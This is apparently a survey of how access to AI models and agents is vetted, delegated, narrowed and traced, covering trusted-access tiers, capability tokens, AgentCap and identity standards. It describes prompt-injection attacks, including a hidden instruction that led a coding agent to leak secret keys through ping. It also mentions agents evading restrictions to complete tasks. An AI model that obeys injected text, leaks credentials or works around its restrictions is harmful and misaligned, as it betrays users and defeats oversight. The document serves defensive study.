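A system at the top level of the autonomy scale can acquire resources or start other agents, and this level pushes it towards the frontier tier. But autonomy depends largely on the software around a model, and anyone can put a downloaded model into an agent loop, so a rating made before release may not hold. A regulator could rate a small open model as a simple teaching aid, and a week later someone could be using it to run fifty agents. Toh and Jain accept this for low tiers because they think a weak model can do only limited damage. Their scheme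 therefore depends mostly on measuring ability correctly before release.

### Vetted access for security and biology

The leading developers have adopted much of what Shevlane proposed, most visibly for cybersecurity. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it, so a developer cannot tell defensive requests from malicious ones by their content alone. OpenAI therefore began vetting users for security work in February 2026, as announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Its programme, Daybreak, now has two levels above ordinary use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three such levels.

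| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Analysing malware, checking that fixes work | Organisations and individuals |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code for them | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions |
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals |
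| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code for them | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Testing power grids, flight systems and similar targets | Organisations, up to 25 users |

These tiers mostly change which requests a model will help with. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. OpenAI's higher tiers likewise reduce refusals, and Red adds models specialised for security. Customers of both companies get a less restricted query interface but not activations or weights, so the programmes would be of little use to an evaluator looking for signs of dishonesty inside a model.

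The conditions become stricter with each tier. Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID. Organisations that want Red Team Access must attest that they carry out background checks, control staff devices and restrict outgoing network connections. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key whose secret the owner can't copy to another device. Such a key makes an account harder to steal, but it can't stop a legitimate user from misusing the account.

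Biology has followed a similar path. In August 2026 Anthropic said that Fable 5 was unusable for professional research in biology because it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme. OpenAI announced a specialised model in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. A further tier, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biological work.

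### The government as gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government also began to influence who gets new models first. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners through its API and Codex, but not ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government went further and approved each customer, with about 20 partners at launch. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. The restriction was temporary, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models for ordinary use.

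President Trump had signed an executive order on the subject earlier that month, which the government published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026). It sets out a voluntary procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of what models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to determine which are "covered frontier models".
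3. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before release to selected partners, so the public may wait much longer. The order calls for confidentiality and security protections, but it does not specify whether "access" means querying a model, reading its activations or holding its weights, and it does not require the government's access to end after the 30 days. Agencies may have settled these two points in the detailed framework they finished in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models the framework covered.

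The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The objection has some force, because in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. A developer that knows this may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Shevlane's suggestion that governments could regulate access was meant to reduce the power of gatekeepers, but here the government has become a second gatekeeper, whose rules outsiders cannot read.

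### Comparing vetted access with capabilities

Vetted access is graduated. A security team can get more help than the public without getting the weights, and a company can give different teams different tiers. Access is also revocable in the sense that the developer can refuse the next request. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can end an individual's approval if they turn off the required account security.

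However, withdrawing access can cut off more users than necessary. In Anthropic's two higher tiers, an organisation that exceeds its limit on users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. With a separate Redell link for each user, the developer could cut off only the users over the limit. Mistakes can also be hard to undo. When OpenAI found a fault in its own verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, without promising to restore it.

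OpenAI has moved closer to capabilities in one respect. Programs using its main API can specify standard, Blue or Red access for each request. On earlier models, a request that specified no level received the highest one the customer had, which was a form of ambient authority. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets only standard access. This prevents accidents more than attacks, because a program that an attacker controls can still request Red access if its key allows it.

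The biggest difference is who can narrow the access. Anthropic issues what it calls a "grant" to an organisation, and *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains how an administrator attaches it to particular workspaces. OpenAI has similar controls for roles and projects. But using these controls amounts to editing an access list on the developer's system. Unlike the holder of a macaroon, a running program cannot use its key to make a weaker one for another program.

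Developers mostly forbid customers from passing access to outsiders. OpenAI bans customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for others. Anthropic approves each outside service separately, and the service's customers may not direct the model or see its raw output. Permission to write attack code is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it lasts only an hour and covers only one system, so a developer that has vetted one company has good reason not to let that company choose other users.

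That reason is much weaker inside an approved organisation, where one agent would give another less access than it has. The organisation remains responsible for both, and the second agent would be safer with a narrower token. At present, an administrator would have to set up a separate project for the second agent in advance. OpenAI warns that changes to a project's access can take about 15 minutes to apply, and many agents finish their work sooner.

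## The view that people and agents should hold narrow, revocable tokens

Advocates of capabilities would let one agent make a token for another without waiting for an administrator to set up a project. They want every program to have only the access its current task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. Most of them write about agents and tools, but an outside evaluator could use the same tokens, because reading a model's activations through its developer's interface is also a tool call.

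### The model proposes, other software decides

An operating system does not trust the programs it runs. When a program asks to open a file, the system checks whether it has permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues for treating the model inside an agent the same way. Training a model to resist manipulation is useful, but attackers have kept finding ways around such training, first in image classifiers and then in language models. The security guarantee should therefore come from a reference monitor, a mechanism outside the model that checks every access the agent attempts. It can block a forbidden action whether the cause is an injected instruction, a mistake or an unintended goal.

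One attack in that paper exploited the excess access of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but it allowed `ping` without asking. The agent followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a code file, read secret keys from a settings file, and pinged an address that contained them. The lookup of that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. A token that only allowed the agent to edit two source files would not have let it read the settings file or contact the attacker's address.

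In at least six of the eleven real attacks the paper covers, the agent had more access than it needed. But in all eleven, information also reached a place it should not have, which narrower access does not always prevent.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes the underlying fault as merging the decision about which action to take with the decision about whether to allow it. An agent with standing credentials makes both decisions at once, so an attacker who influences its choice of action also gets that action allowed.

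*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, built by Amazon researchers, in which the surrounding software creates one token for each thing an agent may use, such as a directory or a network allowance. Every operation on files, the network or the model requires a token as an input, so injected text "can change what the model asks for but not what it may do". Agents can also write new tools, each of which must declare the tokens it needs. The researchers have machine-checked proofs that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's. They have not proved that nobody can forge a token, and rely on the process that builds the software to prevent it.

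*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) puts the capability check in a programming language. The agent submits code, and before the code runs, a trusted compiler verifies which capabilities it uses. The design accounts for the possibility that a cloud-hosted model is cooperating with an attacker.

### A token chain for the evaluator

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format that could express most of the evaluator's grant. The document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. It extends OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf at another.

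Each token lists the tools its holder may call and the values allowed for each argument. It also has an expiry time, a limit on further delegation and the holder's public key. Suppose the developer stores the activations on its own servers and the model has 40 layers. The evaluator's tokens might look like this, with a call budget added because Niyikiza's format has none:

| | First agent's token | Second agent's token |
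|---|---|---|
| **Who signs it** | The developer | The first agent |
| **Component and operations** | Query the model, read stored activations | Read stored activations |
| **Model version** | The version under test | The version under test |
| **Layers** | 1 to 40 | 40 only |
| **Budget** | 200,000 calls | 5,000 calls |
| **Expiry** | Day 30 | Two hours from now |
| **Further delegation** | Up to two more links | None |

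To make the second token, the first agent chooses the narrower values, inserts the second agent's public key and a hash of its own token, and signs the result with its own private key. As with a macaroon, it can do this without contacting the issuer.

The developer does have to anticipate which arguments later tokens will need to restrict, because once a token restricts any argument of a tool, every token made from it must restrict exactly the same ones. If the developer's token listed only the model version, the first agent could not add a restriction on layers later. The developer's token therefore has to list layers too, even though it allows all 40.

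Suppose an injected instruction leads the second agent to try to read every layer. If it asks for layer 12 with its own token, the server refuses because the token allows only layer 40. If it changes "40" to "1 to 40" in the token, the first agent's signature no longer matches. If it signs a new token for itself that covers all the layers, the signature is valid, but the server still refuses because the second agent's token forbids further delegation and the new token allows more than its parent does.

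The server catches all of these attempts by checking the whole chain at every request:

1. It verifies that the developer signed the first token.
2. It verifies that the key named in the first token signed the second, and that the second contains the hash of the first.
3. It compares the two tokens. The second may not add a tool, loosen a value, expire later or allow a longer chain.
4. It checks the requested tool, version and layer against the second token.
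5. It verifies a fresh signature on this particular request, made with the second agent's private key.
6. It deducts the call from the budget.

If the evaluator is running two evaluations for the same developer, the hash prevents someone from presenting a token made for one as part of the other.

The first five steps follow Niyikiza's procedure and need only the developer's public key. Another company could therefore store the activations and check requests itself, which macaroons do not allow.

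The sixth step is difficult because a signed token cannot keep a running count. If the first agent has 200,000 calls and gives fifty agents 5,000 each, every token is narrower than its parent, but together they allow 250,000 calls. The server therefore has to charge each call to the first agent's budget as well. L3M handles this by having a parent lend part of its budget to each child. Eisenach and colleagues have proved that an agent and all its descendants cannot spend more than the original budget, but so far only for a single round of loans.

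### Keeping the token away from the model

An agent's prompt is a poor place for a token because the model can copy the token into any message. Niyikiza adds that other components can see the model's context, tool results and messages between agents. The model does not need to see the token, since the surrounding software can attach it after the model writes the tool call. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which sends the token in an HTTP header, separate from the content of the web request. L3M stores its tokens in a directory that the agent can neither read nor change.

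Tokens can still leak, for example through a log file or a compromised tool. Proof of possession, the fresh signature in step 5, requires a thief to have the agent's private key as well to use a stolen token. The signature covers the tool, the arguments and the time, so a thief who also copies a signed request can repeat only that request, and only for about a minute. Repeating a payment could still do harm, so for actions with lasting effects Niyikiza requires the server to remember each signed request and refuse it the second time.

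Neil Madden objected on the OAuth mailing list that Niyikiza's design gives the second agent the first agent's broader token, because the second agent has to present the whole chain. With macaroons, whoever receives a narrowed token does not receive the signature of the broader one. Niyikiza replied that the second agent cannot use the broader token without the first agent's private key. He conceded that his tokens lack this property of macaroons, and that anyone who steals a private key can do everything the matching token allows until the token expires or someone revokes it.

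The reply is sound if every agent has its own key. If an evaluator ran all fifty agents with one shared key, any of them could use the first agent's token, which would undo the narrowing.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that sits between agents and tools. At every handover, the broker issues a new token bound to the identity of the program receiving it, so another program that steals the token can't use it. Agents have to contact the broker each time they delegate, but the broker can revoke a token and every token derived from it.

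Proof of possession does not protect against an agent that an attacker has fooled, because the agent still has its key and the surrounding software will sign any permitted call the model outputs. The second agent could waste all 5,000 of its calls this way, but it could not read layer 12.

### AgentCap

AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built at Virginia Tech, requires a new token for each action. It sits between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. The model proposes a call with a declared purpose. A policy engine determines whether to issue a token, and a separate gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call.

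The token binds an agent and a session to one action, one resource and one declared purpose. It has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. It also records the agent's trust score, any permissions the agent needed beforehand, any combinations of permissions the policy forbids, and a reference to the audit log. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

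The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- AgentCap has not sandboxed the agent for earlier behaviour.
- The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the declared purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already has any tokens that this one depends on. Before sending money, for example, it must have a token for checking the balance.
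- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination.

The declared purpose gives little protection by itself, because a manipulated model can still declare "pay bill". Checking where arguments come from protects more. Suppose a transaction record contains hidden text telling the agent to pay an attacker. Paying someone is an allowed purpose, but AgentCap blocks the payment because the recipient's details appear only in untrusted text. It would allow the payment if the user had named the same recipient in the request.

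An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. If a, r, b, e and d are the parent token's action, resource, call budget, expiry and remaining delegation depth, the child's values must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The strict inequality for depth means that every chain eventually ends. The two equalities make AgentCap less flexible than Niyikiza's format. The first agent could allow fewer calls and less time when it passed on its token for reading activations, but it could not narrow the token from 40 layers to one unless the policy already listed layer 40 as a separate resource.

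AgentCap's trust score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. Each normal outcome raises it by 1% of its distance from 1. A refused request, or a completed call that the host software flags as abnormal, cuts it by 30%. Three of these in a row reduce the starting score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. AgentCap removes the agent's write permission after the second, and revokes all its tokens and sandboxes it after the third.

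After one refusal, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8, the score that the sample policy requires for sending money. An attacker who cannot redirect a payment might therefore block legitimate ones by planting text that leads the agent to make calls that are refused. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings of the trust system, and the legitimate request in each trial went through, but they do not report testing this kind of attack.

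### What the benchmarks measured

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (949 cases) and InjecAgent (1,054 cases). In each case, an injected instruction competes with the user's request, and the attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | User's task completed under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
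|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in task completion on AgentDojo could be chance, but the drop in successful attacks is too large to be. AgentCap did reduce task completion on InjecAgent, and it also reduced completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no attack. The GPT-5.4 runs had reasoning switched off, which may have made the unprotected model more vulnerable to attack than in normal use.

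Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. The first only tried to make the agent write something, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. In the second, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect. In the third, the attacker supplied a protected argument through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. AgentCap enforced its policy against the last two kinds, but the policy had gaps.

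Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and finalized them before the test. For InjecAgent, they also used the benchmark's own list of which tool each task legitimately needs. This setup fairly tests whether AgentCap can enforce a good policy, but the zeros are weaker evidence about agents whose users might ask for anything.

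In Progent, the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 59.64% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

### Who writes the policy

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies policy as one of the main unsolved problems. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets a new task in ordinary language with every conversation, and the task may change along the way. A person or program must turn a request such as "find out why sales fell" into a list of files and operations, and a reference monitor will enforce that list even if it is wrong.

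*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) tries to automate the translation without having a language model do it. The system compares the user's question with every permission in an organisation and selects the closest matches that the user is entitled to. For "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?" it might select permission to read project records and personnel records. It puts these permissions into a macaroon before any agent starts work, and the agents can then narrow the macaroon further.

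The system selected exactly the right permissions over 90% of the time, in about 17 milliseconds, on software with more than 3,100 possible operations. It removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have if they could do everything the user can. But if the system omits a permission, the agents cannot add it. Even a correct selection can be broad, since permission to read personnel records may cover far more than one person's salary.

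*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes matching an agent's permissions to the stakes. An agent could have standing permissions for routine, easily reversed tasks, based on its reputation or safety certificates. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, it would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, sometimes with human approval. An agent that delegates a subtask would pass on only the permissions that subtask requires. The paper also proposes limiting which permissions an agent can pass on at all, because an agent may be good at a task but bad at judging whether to trust another agent with it.

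### Drafts, prototypes and deployments

Under all four main proposals, delegation can only narrow access, but the proposals differ in what can be narrowed and how much of each has been built.

| Proposal | What the next agent's token can narrow | If someone copies the token | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentCap** | Number of calls, lifetime, further delegation | The gateway checks which agent is presenting it | Research prototype, tested on benchmarks |
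| **Attenuating Authorization Tokens** | Tools, argument values, lifetime, further delegation | It needs the holder's private key | IETF draft with a reference implementation |
| **Agent Identity Protocol** | Tools, spending limit, lifetime, further delegation | It can work until it expires | Open-source code, tested on one computer |
| **Delegation Capability Tokens** | Resources and operations | Not specified | Suggestion without a protocol |

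Tomašev and colleagues propose Delegation Capability Tokens. Their example is a token that limits a Google Drive connection to reading one project folder. It would be built from macaroons or from Biscuits, a similar format that uses public keys. They offer the example as an illustration, not a finished design.

The Agent Identity Protocol uses Biscuit tokens for delegation. In one of Prakash's examples, an organising agent starts with access to every tool and a $5.00 limit. It gives a research agent access to search and browsing, with a limit of 50 cents. The research agent then gives a temporary helper access to search only, with a limit of 10 cents. Each agent must record why it is delegating. Each spending limit applies to a single token, and the protocol leaves other software to add up the spending.

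Prakash ran 600 attacks of six types on the protocol, including forged tokens, expired tokens and attempts to widen access, and the protocol rejected all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types, but not excessive delegation or delegation without a stated reason. The protocol's result shows that its code enforces its own rules, but none of the attacks involved an agent misusing a valid token. Prakash also acknowledges that the token alone does not stop someone from reusing a copy before it expires. In a trial with two calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol's checks took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds.

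The proposals also vary in how revocable their tokens are. AgentCap checks for revocation at every link of a chain. Tomašev and colleagues want software to cancel tokens all along a chain if an agent's reputation suddenly drops. The first version of the Agent Identity Protocol relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour. Niyikiza's draft doesn't provide a way to revoke individual tokens, a limitation he accepts so that anyone can check a chain without contacting its issuer. This limitation matters less for the evaluator, because every request goes to the developer's own server, which could keep a list of cancelled tokens.

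None of the four proposals comes with evidence of use in a live service. Niyikiza's draft was still an individual submission without an IETF working group's backing when he last updated it in June 2026, and it lapses on 17 December unless he renews it. A second draft from September, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), takes the same approach and states an intention to converge with his. Current practice is further behind. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers, the programs that give agents their tools.

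## The views that tokens need traceable identity or control of conduct

A service can check that a token permits a request without learning who is behind it. Some people accept narrow tokens but also want to trace every action to a person or organisation that can answer for it. Others think somebody also has to control what agents do with their access, because the same permitted call can help or harm.

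### Tracing an agent's actions to a person

An agent that logs in with its user's password looks exactly like the user, so when something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to tell which of them acted, according to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025). Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) calls liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If an agent overspends on a trip or buys something its user had ruled out, a record of who was involved and what authority each had would help establish who should pay.

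South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a system that lets a service verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that this person has permitted the action. Their system builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard that extends OAuth. It has four steps:

1. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token with information about the user.
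2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which can include a unique identifier and a description of its limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It can limit the task, and it should include an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.
4. The service verifies the tokens before it grants access.

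A description of an agent's limitations can prevent errors that a list of permissions would not. South and colleagues imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment that it cannot process, and the agent recommends a diagnosis without that evidence. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

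Traceability also has a legal purpose. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, people can be responsible for acts that others reasonably believed they had authorised. A signed delegation gives the other party stronger evidence of authority than appearances alone. Companies also cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming their software. When Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, the judge held the airline responsible.

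The main drawback of this design is reduced privacy. The identity provider handles every sign-in, so it can see which services a person's agents use. Flanagan gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that accommodates its user's medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without the current employer finding out. Anyone who could link the agent's requests would learn about both the condition and the interview. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym with each service, or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, though both add complexity. Flanagan also notes that a service can often verify an agent's authority without identifying the person who granted it, which is how a plain capability works.

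### Delegation and impersonation in OAuth

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) already handles part of the problem. It defines a way for a program to trade one token for another at an authorization server. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service cannot tell the program from the user. With delegation, the token separately names the user and the program acting for the user.

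If the evaluator's second agent got its token this way, the token could name the evaluator's account as its subject, the second agent as the current actor, and the first agent as an earlier actor. The developer's server could log all three. But the standard treats earlier actors as "informational only", and the server must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. Suppose the evaluator's account may delete stored replies but the first agent may not. If the authorization server mistakenly gave the second agent a token for deleting replies, the developer's server could not use the record of the first agent to refuse the deletion.

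The token exchange standard allows nested actors, which can record the original chain, so Prakash goes too far in writing that token exchange leaves no record of it. But the authorization server can choose whether to include those actors. The old and new tokens are also largely independent, so revoking the old one does not automatically cancel the new one, whereas destroying one of Redell's links cuts off everyone further down the chain.

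Standards bodies are mostly trying to extend these tools to agents. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. It lists chains of delegation and agents that act for several users among the unsolved problems. Existing standards also lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across several kinds of OAuth token, and McGuinness's draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) proposed one. That version of the draft expired on 1 November.

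The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began similar work in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). Among other things, NIST (2026) asked how to audit agents and ensure that nobody can later deny an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST now plans a project to demonstrate identification and authorization for agents. In November, NIST was still asking whether a demonstration was the best format, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a post based on the responses, NIST said identity systems have had many of these difficulties for decades.

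### Requiring everyone in the chain to have the right

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that the whole chain should count when a system checks a request. A "composite principal" is an ordered list of everyone through whom authority has passed, from the person who started the task to the agent that is about to act. Each entry includes the rights that member had at the time and when they expire. If K₀ is the first member's set of rights and Kₙ the last member's, the chain's effective rights are the intersection of all the sets:

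K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose an analyst at the evaluator starts the first agent, which starts the second, and each has the following rights in the evaluator's systems.

| | Query the model | Read activations | Write to the error log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyst** | yes | yes | no |
| **First agent** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Second agent** | no | yes | yes |
| **Whole chain** | no | yes | no |

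The second agent can read activations for the analyst and do nothing else. An injected instruction cannot make it use a right that the analyst lacks, which is how Tallam's model prevents the confused deputy problem.

However, a member with few rights limits everyone else in the chain. Both agents have permission to write to the error log, but neither can report a fault while working for this analyst, who lacks that permission. The same limit would have stopped the customer from making the Tymshare compiler overwrite the bills, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics, because customers had no access to STAT.

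The effect is worse when the member with few rights is in the middle. If the first agent passed the job through a scheduling agent that had no access to activations, the second agent would lose its access too. An administrator could fix this by letting the scheduler read activations, but the scheduler would then have access that it never uses and that an attacker might use.

Capabilities avoid this by keeping sources of authority separate, as in Hardy's solution for the compiler. Tallam's system could let an agent write to the log in its own name, through a separate chain that starts with its operator. But the agent would then have to use the right chain for each request, and an attacker might trick it into using the wrong one.

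Tallam also requires each member's rights to fall within those of the previous member, as with macaroons. If every delegation follows this rule, the intersection equals the last member's set, so computing it checks that nobody widened a grant. Each delegator signs its step, and every decision produces a record of the full chain and the policy rules applied. In Tallam's tests of the core software, the limits held in every trial and each check took less than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

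### Adding responsibility to capabilities

A capability works for whoever has it, so critics argued that capability systems could not record whom to blame. Miller, Donnelley and Karp answered them in 2007 in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* with a protocol called Horton. Each party places intermediary objects between its own programs and everyone else's. Outgoing requests pass through a "proxy" and incoming ones through a "stub". Both carry the name of the party at the other end and can log requests or shut off the connection.

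Suppose the evaluator hires a contractor to analyse the activations stored on the developer's server. With Horton, the evaluator would pass on access as follows:

1. The evaluator's proxy asks the developer's stub to make a new stub for the contractor.
2. The developer makes one, labels it with the contractor's identity and wraps it so that only the contractor can open it.
3. The evaluator forwards the package.
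4. The contractor unwraps it through a short exchange with the developer, then makes a proxy labelled with the developer's identity.

If the developer did not wrap the stub, the evaluator could use it and the contractor would get the blame. The exchange in step 4 prevents a different trick, in which the evaluator substitutes a fake data store and the contractor blames the developer for bad data. Once the connection exists, the developer can cut off the contractor without cutting off the evaluator.

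Horton requires the developer to take part in every handover, whereas holders can narrow macaroons and signed certificates offline. The developer also needs some reason to believe that the contractor is not just the evaluator under another name. Until it has one, it should hold the evaluator responsible. The evaluator can bypass Horton by sharing its own stub, but the developer will then blame the evaluator for whatever the contractor does.

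Miller, Donnelley and Karp also explain why tracing cannot replace narrow access. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they have read-only access to the history. If one of them posts abuse, somebody can restore the page and suspend the culprit. Tracing works well on a wiki because the damage can be repaired. It would help a developer much less after a leak of model weights, which is hard to repair.

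Karp now edits a report on the same problem for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. In this early draft, *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues argue that responsibility can pass along a chain one step at a time. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the access, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. Alice does not need to know who Dave is, so nobody needs a global register of identities. This protects privacy better than naming everyone to the service, but an injured party depends on each link to identify the next. If Carol's company has closed or refuses to cooperate, the injured party cannot trace the misuse to Dave this way.

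Bucci and colleagues think an agent that exists for minutes can never be the responsible party. They compare its identifier to the vehicle identification number of a car that hit yours, which matters much less than who was driving. But they doubt that responsibility will deter much, because nobody can punish an agent and its user may have written a harmless prompt. They also ask how anyone would keep track of hundreds of agents that may be gone before the system writes a log entry.

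Bucci and colleagues also criticise tokens that forbid further delegation, an option in Niyikiza's format. A holder can still share access by handing over a secret key or forwarding someone else's requests, and the log will then record the wrong party. They would rather let the holder delegate openly, so that the new holder has narrower access and the log records who used it.

### Permitted calls that do harm

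Neither tracing nor narrowing access determines how an agent uses the access it legitimately has. An evaluator might read a model's last layer to detect lies, or to train another model to lie undetected, and the calls would be identical. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due. The agent needs permission to move money, and unless that permission is very narrow, the agent might put the money into a risky investment.

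Harm can also come from a combination of calls. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be allowed, but together they can leak the file. Tallam's system therefore keeps a record of each session and can forbid outside messages once an agent has read something confidential. This resembles information-flow control but is simpler. Besides allowing or refusing a call, the system can pause the agent, ask a person, narrow the agent's rights, rewrite the call, wait for a condition or undo earlier steps, though some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

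Developers also filter requests to their models, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. These filters can stop a customer with a valid token from causing harm, but they also make mistakes, as biologists found with Fable 5.

Asking a person to approve doubtful calls avoids some of these mistakes, but people tire of being asked. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who approves requests with less and less thought and finally grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions.

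### Teaching a model who may authorise what

Developers also train models to judge instructions and approvals. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should act and why, Claude should treat instructions in an email or document as information, not as orders. Similarly, if another agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action. Authority to approve cannot grow as it passes down a chain of agents, and Claude should check approvals with serious consequences against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible.

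This is close to attenuation, but it relies on the model's judgment, whereas a macaroon relies on a keyed hash. A model can apply the rule to situations nobody wrote a token for, but an attacker may persuade the model to break it.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's abilities, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The last requirement addresses Bucci and colleagues' concern that agents will evade restrictions to get a job done. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there are no results to judge it by. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

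South and colleagues conclude that rules in ordinary language are "not reliable enough" to enforce a policy by themselves. A phrase such as "private emails" can mean different things in different contexts. They propose having a language model translate the user's wishes into a formal list of permitted resources, which the user checks and ordinary software enforces. They concede that users may miss errors in the translation and that an attacker could manipulate the model into writing too broad a policy.

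How well a model applies the rules it was taught to new situations seems to depend on how developers teach them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. A developer who trained a model only on sample messages about relayed approvals might therefore get one that handles the samples well but little else.

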